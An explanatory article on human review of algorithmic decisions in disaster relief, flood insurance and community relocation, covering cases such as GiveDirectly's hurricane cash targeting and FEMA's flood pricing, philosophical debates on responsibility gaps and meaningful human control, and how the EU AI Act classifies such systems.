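# Human review of algorithmic decisions in disaster relief, climate insurance and relocation

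## What these systems decide and where people take part

Governments, charities and insurers use algorithms to help decide who receives money after a disaster, what a household pays for flood insurance, when a policy pays out, and which homes or villages move first from a dangerous coast or river. An algorithm here is any fixed procedure that turns data about people or places into a number, a ranking or a yes or no. It can be a simple rule, such as a wind speed in a contract that triggers a payout, or a neural network whose workings are hard to interpret. The usual safeguard against mistakes is human review, which requires that a person approve the system's recommendation or be able to change it.

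Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a given task. People have to monitor the system and its output, and intervene when the output is wrong. To intervene, they need enough understanding to recognise the problem and the power to act on it. Whether reviewers have either depends a good deal on at what stage of the process they take part.

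Most of these processes follow the same steps. People or instruments collect data, a model turns the data into an estimate, and a threshold or ranking turns the estimate into a recommendation. The recommendation then takes effect, and the people it affects may have a way to appeal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) makes a similar distinction between prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. The distinction matters because a person can take part in one step but not the next.

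### Cash after a hurricane

After hurricanes hit Puerto Rico and then Florida in autumn 2022, GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households, wanted to find those worst hit without sending staff. GiveDirectly's *How AI helped 6x our disaster response speed* (2023) describes the steps. People labelled about 500 buildings in aerial photographs as damaged or undamaged, based on signs such as stripped shingles and debris. A Google team then ran a damage-prediction model over the hundreds of thousands of structures in the images. GiveDirectly combined the results with government figures on income and food-stamp use, and selected areas by weighing damage, poverty and population. These included 386 census block groups (small statistical districts) in Florida. An app for people on food stamps invited its users in the selected areas to enrol, and $700 usually arrived within a day. Fortune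 (2024) reported that the charity worked in much the same way after hurricanes Helene and Milton, and CBS News reported that it paid about 1,000 households that time.

People took part early in this process, when they labelled buildings, chose weights and selected areas. GiveDirectly does not describe inspecting individual homes, and it did not ask people who enrolled for further proof of need. This spared people in trouble a lot of paperwork, but it also means that a family outside the chosen areas received no invitation, and so no refusal it could appeal.

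The standard measure of this kind of failure is exclusion error, the share of people entitled to help whom a targeting method leaves out. Its size depends on who counts as entitled. GiveDirectly reports that about a quarter of all food-stamp recipients use the app. If every recipient in a chosen area counted as entitled, and the app's reach there matched the national figure, the exclusion error would be about 75% even if the damage model made no mistakes. The charity says it missed undocumented people and people without smartphones, among others, and it treats the remote programme as a supplement to other aid.

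### A premium and a payout

The US government sells flood insurance through the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP), which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs. El Diario NY's *El seguro federal contra inundaciones sube 90% y millones quedan expuestos* (2026), which reports an Associated Press analysis, counts 4.5 million policies at roughly $1,100 a year each. The current pricing method took full effect in April 2023, according to FEMA's *NFIP’s Pricing Approach*. It uses facts about each property, and Congressional Research Service's *National Flood Insurance Program Risk Rating 2.0* (2024) lists several, including distance from water, foundation type, height of the lowest floor, earlier claims and the cost of rebuilding. A formula turns these into a full-risk price, but Congress has limited the yearly increase for a primary residence to 18%.

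Here too, people take part mainly at the start, when officials and actuaries build the formula and legislators set the limit. According to the Congressional Research Service, as of May 2024 there was no procedure for appealing premium changes under the new method. A homeowner could appeal against the official flood map, but winning would not change the premium.

Parametric insurance also pays claims without anyone assessing the actual loss. It pays when a measured or modelled index crosses a trigger, such as a wind speed or a forecast probability. A trigger is a threshold, fixed in advance, that releases money or action when it is reached. A hypothetical policy might pay $10,000 if the gauge at a certain airport records a gust of at least 120 km/h. It would pay nothing for a storm that peaks at 118 km/h at the airport, even if the storm takes the roof off a house ten miles away, but would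 pay in full for a 125 km/h gust that does no damage. Both outcomes are examples of basis risk, the risk that a trigger releases money or action when it is not needed, or fails to when it is. Aid agencies also face this risk in anticipatory action, when they release money on the strength of a forecast, before a disaster strikes.

A system has a human in the loop when a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. In the gauge example, an officer would have to sign before any money was paid. A system has a human on the loop when it acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, for instance to stop a payment when the gauge has plainly broken. The invented policy as written includes neither arrangement.

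### Which village moves first

Fiji has more communities that may need to relocate than it can move at once. PreventionWeb's *Climate change forced these Fijian communities to move* reports that the government has earmarked more than 80 communities for possible relocation. FBC News' *Framework to guide relocation of vulnerable communities* (2024) describes an assessment of social, physical and environmental risks and vulnerabilities that officials meant to use in relocating 17 communities. Under its relocation guidelines, the government will pursue a move only when no other adaptation will work or every other option costs too much. A person has to judge whether that condition is met, since no sensor measures it.

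An assessment becomes a ranking when somebody adds up the factors, and how to add them up is a decision that is easy to overlook. Suppose a ministry scores two villages from 0 to 10 on physical exposure and on social need. Village A gets 9 and 4, and village B gets 6 and 8. If exposure counts for 70% of the total, A scores 7.5 and B scores 6.6, so A moves first. If the two factors count equally, A scores 6.5 and B scores 7.0, so B moves first, although the facts about both villages are the same. If B's residents could appeal their flood measurements but not the weights, they could not challenge the decision that put them second.

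### Learned models, fixed formulas and physical simulations

The damage model in Florida uses machine learning. Engineers had software fit the rule for telling damaged roofs from sound ones to labelled photographs, instead of writing the rule themselves. The airport policy is a fixed formula that anyone can check by hand. A physical model simulates the hazard itself, such as how far a storm surge would run inland.

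Real systems combine these methods. FEMA's *Risk Rating 2.0 Methodology and Data Sources* (2021), prepared by the actuarial firm Milliman, explains that the firm took the output of several catastrophe models, which are simulations that estimate the average yearly flood loss at a given location. It then fitted statistical models to that output to predict the simulated loss per $1,000 of property value from features such as elevation and distance to the coast. In these statistical models, the logarithm of the expected loss is a sum of terms, one or more for each feature, so each feature multiplies the loss by some factor. To use invented numbers, a base loss of $2 per $1,000, multiplied by 1.5 for a house near the river and by 0.8 for a raised floor, gives $2.40 per $1,000. That is $720 a year on a house worth $300,000, before expenses and other loadings. Insurance agents receive the result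 as a table of factors, though both simulations and statistical fitting were used to produce it.

Human review should therefore cover formulas and simulations as well as machine learning. With all three, somebody chose the data and the cut-off, and the reviewer receives a finished number. The reviewer can recompute a formula or compare a simulation with past floods. With a learned model, the reviewer can usually check the answer against a photograph or a site visit but can't follow the reasons for it. A bad formula may still harm households even if it is simple and transparent.

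### How far emergency managers have taken these tools up

The market is large, but use seems to lag well behind. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the research organisation RAND, found 1,179 AI-enabled products from 717 companies that could support emergency management in the United States. About 53% serve disaster response, 36% recovery and 12% preparedness. About half were built for the field or had a documented use in it, and most of the rest were general-purpose software. Damage and impact assessment, the task closest to the Florida example, had more products than any other part of recovery. There were few products for services that deal directly with survivors.

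These figures count what companies offer. Jensen and colleagues worked almost entirely from public information and did not observe which offices use which products, or how well the products perform. Their evidence suggests that most state, local, tribal and territorial emergency offices are at the earliest stages of adoption, with the larger and richer ones ahead. They also found little verifiable assurance about how companies govern their AI. Many of these offices will probably first face the question of human review in a purchase contract, before they have formed any habits of use.

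The survey is a poor guide to other sectors and countries. It leaves out mitigation, or work to reduce future risk, which includes most relocation. The federal flood programme already applies its formula to millions of insurance policies. J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data to improve the speed* reports that Malawi, Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of the Congo have adapted a model that uses phone records to select cash recipients.

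### Case review and rule approval

The term "human review" covers two activities. In a case review, a person checks one decision about one household, policy or place. For example, an aid worker might look at photographs of a house that a model classed as undamaged, see a waterline at window height, and add the owner to the aid list. A reviewer's decision that departs from the system's recommendation, as this one does, is called an override. In rule approval, a person or body approves the model, formula, weights or threshold before it is applied to anyone, as when a ministry adopts a scoring sheet or FEMA accepts a rating plan.

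Each activity can find errors that the other will miss. A case reviewer can discover that the file gives the wrong floor height for a particular house, which the people approving the formula would not learn. But a hundred case reviewers could each approve a plausible refusal without noticing that the refusals fall mainly on renters, because that pattern is visible only when somebody looks at the results together.

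While working on tsunami risk, Milliman found an error that only a check on the model was likely to reveal. One commercial model gave extremely high expected losses at many locations, some of them more than 20 miles from the ocean. The vendor agreed that the model's grid, with cells about 132 metres wide, could produce unreasonable values beside water. A homeowner with a strange premium, or an official reviewing it, would have had little chance of tracing it to a grid cell. Milliman wrote conditions for dropping such locations from the analysis. The first alone removed 15% of the locations with any modelled loss, including, by the firm's account, a few that were probably sound.

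Overriding a decision changes the outcome for one household, while changing a weight can reorder every village on a list. Checking 4.5 million flood premiums at five minutes each would take 375,000 hours, so a programme of that size will either review a small selection of cases or rely on whoever approved the rule.

A case review puts a person in the loop only if it happens before the decision takes effect. A review on appeal comes later, when the household may already have gone without help. Rule approval puts nobody in the loop, since actuaries and regulators can spend years on an index policy that then pays out or doesn't without anyone reviewing a claim. Gaube and colleagues draw a related distinction between real-time oversight, in which people correct single outputs, and systemic oversight, in which they monitor aggregate results and recalibrate or retrain the system. Systemic oversight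 continues after launch, so a single approval beforehand does not provide it.

Disputes follow the same division. A person who objects to the decision in a single case needs an appeal, while changing a rule generally takes politics or a court. Magnolia Tribune's *Mississippi Senators want FEMA to halt implementation of Biden-era NFIP Risk Rating* (2026) reports that a group of US senators wrote to FEMA asking it to stop applying the flood pricing method. CBS News' *As risk rises, costly coverage causes thousands of Texans drop flood insurance* reports that a presidential review council concluded that the method should stay but needs improvement. Neither the senators nor the council is checking whether a particular house has the right premium.

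The boundary between the two activities depends on the unit of decision. An official who examines each of the 386 selected areas in Florida carries out 386 case reviews of areas but reviews no households. A requirement that "a human shall review every decision" is badly drafted if it does not specify the unit, because this official's work would satisfy it only if "decision" refers to areas. Labelling the sample of about 500 buildings shaped every later result, but it counts as neither activity. The labellers were helping to build the model, which somebody else still had to approve.

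### Responsibility and error

People who require human review usually hope that involving a person will keep somebody morally responsible for the outcome. This would avoid what philosophers call a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person can properly be held morally responsible. They also hope that the reviewer will catch errors. Whether reviewers do so is an empirical question, and there is reason to doubt it, because people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little independent checking.

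Human review can fail to catch an error and still leave someone answerable for it. Suppose a county officer must sign the list of eligible areas before relief money goes out. The damage model assesses roofs from the air, so it has missed a district where water filled the ground floors but left the roofs intact. The officer knows about this weakness, has a day to check and has the authority to add the district, but signs without looking. The review has not caught the error, but a family that went without relief can point to a person who knew enough to act and could have done so.

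If the list goes instead to a temporary checker who has no say over the formula, and she spots the missing district and gets it added, the review has worked this time. But another family may still miss out because the formula gives poverty too little weight. The checker can't be held accountable for a weight she never saw and couldn't change, and her involvement doesn't establish who is accountable for it. Gaube and colleagues warn of an arrangement worse than either of these, in which oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. In the county's case, that would be an officer who receives the list ten minutes before the transfer, cannot open the images, and signs as a formality.

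## Whether a person's approval keeps someone morally responsible

Suppose a state agency offers homeowners grants to repair their houses after a flood. A software firm has built the agency a tool that compares each application with property records and aerial photographs, then recommends a grant or a refusal. An official must approve each refusal before it takes effect. One official handles 150 refusals in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, or one every three minutes. Her screen shows a name, a case number and the word "refuse", but not the application, the records or the photographs. She can approve the refusal or report a software fault. She cannot award the grant, and she had no part in writing the rules.

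Two of the refusals she approves do serious harm, one because the tool misapplied the agency's rules and the other because it followed them. In the first case, a family owns the lower flat in a two-family house. The upstairs neighbours had already applied, and the tool, which matches applications by street address, treated the family's application as a duplicate. In the second, a family lives in a house inherited from a grandmother, but nobody registered the transfer. The rules require a registered title, so the tool refused the application.

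This system has a human in the loop because an official must approve every refusal before it goes out. Whether her approval makes her or anyone else responsible depends on what she could know and do, and on which kind of responsibility is meant.

### Two conditions and four kinds of responsibility

Philosophers usually set two conditions for holding a person responsible for an outcome. Trystan Goetze, in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* on the American Philosophical Association's blog, calls them the control condition and the epistemic condition. The person must have controlled the actions that caused the outcome and been in a position to know what she was doing. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias specifies that a responsible person knows the particular facts surrounding her action, can freely form a decision, and can choose from a suitable set of alternatives.

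The official meets neither condition for moral responsibility. She doesn't know that there are two homes at the address, and she can't award the grant. Her click is a cause of the refusal only in the sense that the letter would not have gone out without it, and it gives her very little control over who gets help. Ignorance excuses people only when it is not their own doing, so it would not excuse an official who could have opened the file but never bothered, whereas this official has no file to open.

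The word "responsible" also has several senses, and different people can be responsible in each. Blame is the resentment or censure a person deserves for a wrong. Answerability is the duty and ability to explain a decision to those it affects. Legal liability is a duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty, and the law can impose it without fault. Goetze notes that in the 1990s Helen Nissenbaum proposed making software developers strictly liable for their products, much as makers of hazardous materials can be liable even when they have technically done nothing wrong. Forward-looking responsibility is the duty to prevent a harm or stop it from happening again, and a person can have it before anything has gone wrong.

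If the agency appoints a new director the following week, she deserves no blame for the two refusals. She still owes the families an explanation, and she has to get the address matching fixed. The agency may also have to pay compensation, whether or not its staff deserve blame.

Any of these kinds of responsibility can be missing while the others are present. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) describes a European Commission report on self-driving vehicles that lists five possible gaps. There may be nobody to give a public account of a harm, nobody to blame, nobody to pay, nobody with a duty to avoid it, or nobody inclined to take responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) count four, separating moral from public accountability. A compensation fund for wrongly refused families would ensure that somebody pays, but the families might never learn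 why the agency turned them down.

### Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias wrote about machines that keep learning while in use. With ordinary machines, he argues, the maker passes control to the user through the operating manual, which specifies what the machine will do. A person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns down a house in normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes, because people don't expect candles to explode. He thinks learning machines disrupt this arrangement, for five reasons.

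1. As programming moves from written instructions to neural networks and to programs that evolve, programmers lose control of the product. They cannot read what a network has learned or check it line by line.
2. The machine's surroundings increasingly shape its behaviour, along with the program it started with.
3. To adapt, the machine has to learn while it works, and learning by trial and error means making mistakes.
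4. Human experts often cannot supervise it. The machine may have better information than they do, it may work too fast, or supervision may cost too much.
5. People will not give such machines up, because simpler programs that someone could verify cannot do the same work.

Matthias adds the principle that responsibility requires control, and concludes that for a growing class of machine actions nobody has enough control to be justly held responsible. Matthias uses the first four premises to show that there is a gap in responsibility. The fifth makes the gap hard to avoid, since a society that could manage without the machines could decline to use them.

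One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might have been able to prove that average waiting times would eventually fall, but it could not have predicted this wait. Matthias dismisses statistical reliability as an answer because a good average does not rule out a particular error.

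That conclusion seems premature, because people can be responsible for harm from a risk they knowingly accept, even if they can't predict who will be harmed. If tests had shown that 4% of the grant tool's refusals were wrong, then at 150 refusals a day the agency would be wrongly turning away about six families a day. The director could not name these families in advance, but she would know that they existed.

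The argument also covers fewer aid systems than one might expect. The address match is ordinary code that any programmer could have read. A fixed premium formula or a wind-speed trigger does not learn, and a damage model that engineers train once and do not update fits the first premise but not the second or third. Somebody usually did have control over these systems, and the difficulty is working out who.

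In a footnote, Matthias discusses human review of a machine that looks for lung cancer cells in places without a senior pathologist. He calls having an expert verify each diagnosis the "trivial solution", but the machine exists because no expert is available. The official's three minutes reflect a similar pressure, because an agency that fully investigated every refusal would save little by using the tool. But checking an answer can be much quicker than producing one. Comparing two flat numbers, for example, takes a minute, even if estimating the damage takes half a day.

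### Meaningful human control

The most developed account of what a person's involvement must achieve comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Armed forces commonly require an operator somewhere in the chain of decisions that leads to an attack. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* gives reasons to think this requirement is too loose, describing operators who get limited information, have little time, and may be biased by how the system presents its results. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, used the philosophical idea of guidance control to work out a stricter requirement. On this idea, a person controls an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is properly her own.

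They propose two conditions, tracking and tracing. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me*, an interview study of physicians, quotes their wording for tracking, which requires that the system respond to "the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances" and that people be able to verify that it does. Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system has a proper moral understanding of it. That person must understand what the system can do and its likely effects, and must recognise her own part in them.

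The agency refuses duplicate applications to avoid paying twice for the same damage. It would not have paid twice for the downstairs flat, so the tool fails tracking in that family's case because it does not respond to the reason behind the rule. If the software firm had made the tool compare flat numbers as well as street addresses, the tool would have satisfied tracking on this point without anyone's approval. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) also notes that tracking need not involve a direct human action.

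The inherited house is harder to judge. The title requirement has a good reason behind it, to keep out people who claim for houses that aren't theirs, but it doesn't account for another, that the family's home is full of mud. The tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons count or how much, so somebody has to decide.

Tracing fails in a different way, because the staff together have most of the understanding it requires but no one person has enough. The official does not understand the tool. The engineer who wrote the address match knows how it works, but thinks of it as a convenience for staff who will look at each file. The director knows how much the families depend on the result, but has never asked how the tool identifies duplicates. Naming a responsible person would not help much either. As Darapaneni and colleagues point out, a manager who neither understands the system nor can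 change it does not satisfy tracing. Their example is an Indian ration shop that relied on Aadhaar, the national identity system. They think it failed both conditions, because the system did not reflect the constitution's promise of food, and nobody could identify a person who was really responsible when it turned someone away.

On this account, approving each decision is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful control. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* also argues that approval is not sufficient when a system's pace and scale far exceed what people can supervise. One limit of the account is that tracing could succeed through an engineer whom the families will never meet. The engineer might then be open to blame, but the families would still have nobody to ask about the decision.

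### Misplaced blame and many hands

When the refusals reach the newspapers, the agency can point out that a trained official approved every one. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several high-profile accidents involving automated systems, along with their media coverage, and gave this pattern its name. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains that while a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. The operator bears the moral and legal responsibility when the whole system malfunctions, whether or not anyone intended this.

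The official fits this role well because her name is on the approval and the engineer's is not. Blaming her is unfair, and if the agency disciplines her and declares the matter closed, the tool will go on treating neighbours as duplicates. An agency that adds a human approver to ensure that someone is responsible may end up with a person who takes the blame for faults she could not have found.

She may deserve a little blame. If the form states that she has reviewed the application, she is signing a false statement. She could also have told her supervisor that she was approving files she couldn't see. These are failings, but much smaller ones than wrongly refusing a family its repair money, and the agency designed the job that way.

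Philosophers call it the problem of many hands when so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. In this case, a county clerk left flat numbers out of the property register, and the engineer chose to match by street address. A procurement officer accepted the tool after a demonstration on detached houses. A manager set the quota of 150, and the official approved. Goetze, on the Blog of the APA, writes that contributions can be so diffuse that it is hard to assign more than a small percentage of responsibility to each person.

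But several people can each be fully to blame for the same act, as when two people steal a piano together. At the agency, most contributors did not know what the others had done, so they do not meet the knowledge condition for responsibility. Ignorance is a weaker excuse for the people who put the parts together, because finding out how the parts would interact was their job.

As a remedy, Goetze argues that people who build or deploy a computer system are responsible for it in much the way parents are responsible for their children. Parents do not control everything their children do, and others do not blame them as if they had done it themselves, but still expect them to apologise, explain and put things right. Similarly, people who build or deploy a system should explain its decisions, replace it if nobody can explain them, and repair its errors. These duties concern what people do next,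 so there is no need to divide blame for what has already happened. But if five people share a duty, each may wait for another to start, so the agency would still have to assign it to a particular person.

### Changing the official's job

Four things limit the official's control: too little time, too little information, no authority to override the tool, and no say in the rule. The table changes these one at a time.

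| Change | Official who reviews | Firm that designed the tool | Agency that commissioned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time: 30 minutes for each refusal | No blame for the refusals, as she has nothing to read. A stronger duty to report that she cannot see the files | No change | No change |
| Information: the whole file on her screen | Some answerability, as she can tell a family why it lost. A duty to report errors she notices, but no blame for a refusal she cannot stop | Blame for faults it leaves in place after her reports | Blame for continuing after her reports |
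| Authority: she may award the grant | Very little, as a blind override is a guess. A greater risk of unfair blame | No change | As much blame as before, though it may look like less |
| A say in the rule: a vote on eligibility | A share of blame and answerability for the title requirement, but none for the address match | No change | Blame and answerability for the title requirement, now shared with her |

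The first three changes do little separately because the official needs all of them to control a single case. If she has the file, half an hour and the power to award the grant, she becomes fully responsible for the downstairs family's refusal. She could have compared the flat numbers, and she is to blame if she didn't. She also becomes answerable, since she can explain what she decided and why. At half an hour per file, she gets through 15 a day, so the agency would need ten officials to do the work that one does now.

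Her responsibility adds to other people's without replacing it. Matthias's point about operating manuals helps divide the rest between the firm and the agency. If the firm's documentation warned that the tool treats one street address as one home, the agency bought the tool knowing this and should have allowed for it. If the documentation didn't mention this, more of the blame stays with the firm. In either case, the agency decides how many files an official must clear in a day and what information she can see, so it remains responsible for whether officials are able to check the tool's decisions.

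The family in the inherited house gains nothing from these improvements. The official can see the whole file, but it shows an unregistered title, and the rule requires a registered one. The tool has made no mistake for her to correct. She can explain the refusal to the family and report how many others are in the same position. But blame and answerability for the requirement belong to the people who approved it, unless she has a vote on it or the discretion to waive it.

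Authority also seems to affect how responsible people feel. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. Each time, participants had up to seven seconds to select an action or reject them all. The screen showed six actions, but a simulated support system limited each group to six, four, two or one by greying out the rest. In the last round, every action led to a crash. Afterwards, people who could select only one action felt less morally responsible than the others, and felt that they had known less and had done less to cause the crash. Having two, four or six actions made no significant difference.

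The participants with one action could still have rejected it, much as the official can decline to approve. They did so in only about 3% of their decisions, compared with under 2% across all groups. Faas and colleagues think this was probably because doing nothing could not resolve the situation. They call such options pseudo-choices and argue that oversight based on them should not satisfy regulators. The participants were mostly inexperienced and nothing real was at stake, so the experiment is only a rough guide to how an official would feel. The group with one selectable action felt least responsible, but it also made the most accurate decisions, because the support system had been built to leave the right action available.

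### Philosophers who deny that there is a gap

According to Danaher, Daniel Tigard thinks much of the debate is confused. Tigard sees no responsibility gap, because either the machine's conduct traces back to a human, who is then responsible, or no one is a fitting subject of blame and it is a mistake to demand a culprit. Königs has asked those who believe in such gaps to say more precisely when they occur and why they would matter. Himmelreich argues that commanders have control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm, by virtue of being in command.

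*In the loop, out of sync*, an anonymised abstract for a 2026 conference in Utrecht, offers a more practical version. It cites Köhler and colleagues, who argue that the standards of negligence and recklessness cover the vast majority of supposed responsibility gaps. On this view, people are to blame if they deploy a system without testing it properly, or if they know of a danger and carry on.

Those who believe in responsibility gaps reply that current learning systems are unpredictable in principle, so blaming anyone for a particular output would be unjust unless someone had suitably constrained the system. Tigard's dilemma also seems to be mainly about blame. A family may have nobody to resent for an unforeseeable error and still need an explanation, money and a promise that somebody will fix the tool.

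The sceptics have the stronger argument in the agency's case. Two-family houses are common, and testing the tool on a street of them would have revealed the problem. The agency could have ordered such a test, and its failure to do so looks like negligence. A responsibility gap in the strict sense would require an error that no reasonable test could have found. Still, the sceptics' argument shows only that somebody is responsible, and the family has to find out who.

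### Tragic choices

Danaher accepts that machines can open gaps in responsibility and argues that some of them are welcome. He starts from tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and no decision can satisfy them all. A doctor who can save only one of two patients still owes something to the one who dies. People cope by persuading themselves that there was no real conflict, by passing the choice to someone else, or by making it and living with the guilt. Passing the choice to other people moves the burden to them, as with the content moderators who view disturbing material so that other users of a social network don't have to. A machine feels no distress, so delegating to it causes less suffering. But people get that benefit only if they don't then look for a human to carry the burden.

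Disaster aid involves choices like this. If 1,000 households qualify for grants and the agency has money for 600, 400 will go without, however well it chooses. Making one official choose which households go without would be cruel, and blaming her for any particular choice would be unfair.

Danaher considers the objection that a lottery could settle such choices without a sophisticated machine. He agrees that it sometimes should, but thinks that in other cases people want a decision that weighs the competing claims. Di Nucci objects that hospital managers who let a machine allocate their budget remain as responsible as if they had done it themselves. Danaher replies that delegating can be blameless even when the choice itself is painful. For example, two farmers who send a boundary dispute to an arbitrator have acted well, and the arbitrator's ruling is not theirs. He adds that nobody should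 be blamed for a tragic choice in the first place.

A third worry is that organisations will call any decision tragic to escape responsibility for it. Danaher answers that they should openly establish beforehand that the choice really is tragic and that the benefits of delegating it outweigh the drawbacks. Danaher also suggests that social insurance funds could compensate people for serious unexpected harm.

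These conditions narrow the argument considerably. The refusal of the downstairs family was a mistake that no competing obligation required. Even where money runs short, somebody has to decide to let a machine choose, and somebody has to check that it weighs the right things. Danaher's argument therefore relieves the person who reviews single cases, but leaves plenty of responsibility with those who approve the rule.

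A fourth objection is that writing an algorithm forces its makers to state their trade-offs, which could make tragic choices harder to ignore and increase the burden. Danaher replies that designers can build systems that do not reveal how they balance competing factors, and that this is sometimes preferable. This answer is less convincing for public aid. Such a system may spare officials some anguish, but a family cannot contest how the factors were balanced if nobody can describe it.

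### The claim that people are owed a human decision

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that handing a high-stakes decision to AI can degrade human dignity even if the AI always reaches the same conclusion as human experts. She holds that people are entitled to recognition respect, which is owed to them because they are human moral agents. When a decision will change someone's life, this respect requires that a person who understands what it means for that particular life endorse and communicate it. Judges and doctors are her main examples, because they already have duties to the individuals in front of them. She also thinks that decision-makers who stop making such judgements lose something, because they exercise their own moral capacities less. She concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that public deliberation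 should settle which.

Susienka doubts that the official's signature is enough. Reviewers face pressure to go along with the system, and she quotes Karen Yeung's warning, in a 2019 Council of Europe report, about "largely totemic humans" whose main role is to take the blame. An official who sees only a case number cannot recognise anybody, because she doesn't know that the second refusal concerns a grandmother's house with a family in it. If Susienka is right, the agency owes the family someone who has read the file and will speak to them, which demands more than approval. Ji (2026) also complains, in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, that discussions of oversight centre on the operator and neglect whether the affected person can question the decision.

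However, waiting for a human decision keeps a family in a damaged house longer. Susienka concedes that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and that people with experience of biased officials may prefer a machine. Her argument is strongest where a relationship already exists. An official handling strangers' files has a weaker relationship with them than a doctor has with a patient, although Susienka does include the duties that citizens owe one another. Her argument also seems more persuasive for refusals than for grants, because a family that quickly receives the money it asked for has little reason to feel that the agency failed to see its members as human.

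### Whom the public blames

*In the loop, out of sync* also reports two online experiments on how people without special training assign blame. Participants read about a hospital's AI triage system that misclassified a patient, who died a preventable death. They rated the responsibility of the AI system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it. The nurse, IT staff and board correspond fairly well to the official, the software firm and the agency.

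In the first experiment, 260 people each read one of three versions, in which the nurse had to authorise each decision (in the loop), could step in when necessary (on the loop), or had no control once the system was running (out of the loop). In the second, 520 people read versions that combined these three arrangements with a system that either met or violated the tracking and tracing conditions. The table gives the results for each agent. Cohen's d measures a difference between groups in standard deviations, and partial eta squared is roughly the share of variation in the ratings that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside.

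| Agent rated | Experiment 1: in or on the loop, compared with out of the loop | Experiment 2: tracking and tracing met, compared with violated |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Effectively the same | No significant difference |
| Nurse | Very large difference (d above 1.39) | No significant difference |
| IT staff | Medium to large difference (d above 0.73) | Significant difference (partial eta squared 0.021) |
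| Hospital board | Medium to large difference (d above 0.73) | Significant difference (partial eta squared 0.034) |

Ratings barely changed between the in-the-loop and on-the-loop versions, although lawyers and regulators treat that distinction as important. In the second experiment, failures of tracking and tracing increased the blame placed on the IT staff and the board, but the nurse's rating did not change significantly. The abstract describes the effects on the IT staff and the board as pronounced, but they explain only about 2% and 3% of the variation. If people judge aid decisions in the same way, they would blame the official about as much whether or not anyone in the organisation understood the tool, as one would expect in a moral crumple zone.

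The abstract argues that such judgements matter for governance because people may be less willing to comply with a system of responsibility if it clashes with their intuitions and so seems arbitrary or unfair. That is a good reason for an agency to explain who is responsible and why, but it does not make the intuitions correct. Whether the nurse deserves blame depends on what she knew and could do, and Danaher notes that psychologists have found that people tend to overestimate how much control others have. The participants also judged a short story about a death in a hospital, and their judgements may not carry over to refused repair grants.

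Lay people also make some judgements that few philosophers would accept. In the drone experiment, Faas and colleagues found that participants held the AI and its developers equally responsible, although most theories of moral agency exclude computer systems. If popular opinion decided who was responsible, the tool would be partly responsible for the two refusals, even though it cannot apologise to either family or pay for the repairs.

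## What laws and aid agencies require of human review

To comply with a rule on human review, an organisation must work out whether the rule covers its decision, who has to review the decision, what the reviewer must be able to do, and what the people affected can demand. The European Union has the most detailed rules on these points, so suppose the agency awarding repair grants is in an EU country.

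### Decisions that the EU's AI Act covers

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places heavy duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. A list called Annex III names many of the uses that put a system in this class, and four entries matter in a disaster:

- **Public assistance:** systems that public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use to judge who is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.
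- **Life and health insurance:** systems that assess individuals' risks or set their premiums.
- **Emergency response:** systems that classify emergency calls, or dispatch and prioritise emergency services.
- **Migration, asylum and border control:** systems that, for example, help authorities examine asylum, visa and residence applications.

The Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their output, and its recitals exclude systems that follow rules written solely by people. It therefore does not cover a wind-speed trigger in a contract. It probably does cover the grant tool, because the tool interprets aerial photographs, although its address match is ordinary code.

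The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains how to read the list. According to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the guidelines are not law, but supervisory authorities will use them as a starting point, and the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

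A system stays on the high-risk list even if a human reviewer is added, because classification depends on the purpose the provider intends it for. The grant tool would therefore be high-risk even if the official spent half an hour on every file. The Commission's examples of public assistance don't mention disaster grants, but they include housing benefits and minimum income, and a grant to repair a family's home seems similar enough to count. Tax relief is not covered. A system that only flags applications for a case handler to check for fraud is still high-risk, because a flag can delay or suspend a payment.

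A provider can claim an exemption if its system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects departures from past patterns of decisions, or prepares for an assessment that someone else will make. The provider judges this for itself, but it can't use the exemption for a system that profiles people. One of the Act's examples of a narrow procedural task is detecting duplicates, the task the tool got wrong for the downstairs family. But the software firm could not avoid the duties by selling its address match as a separate module, because the European Commission treats linked components as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual.

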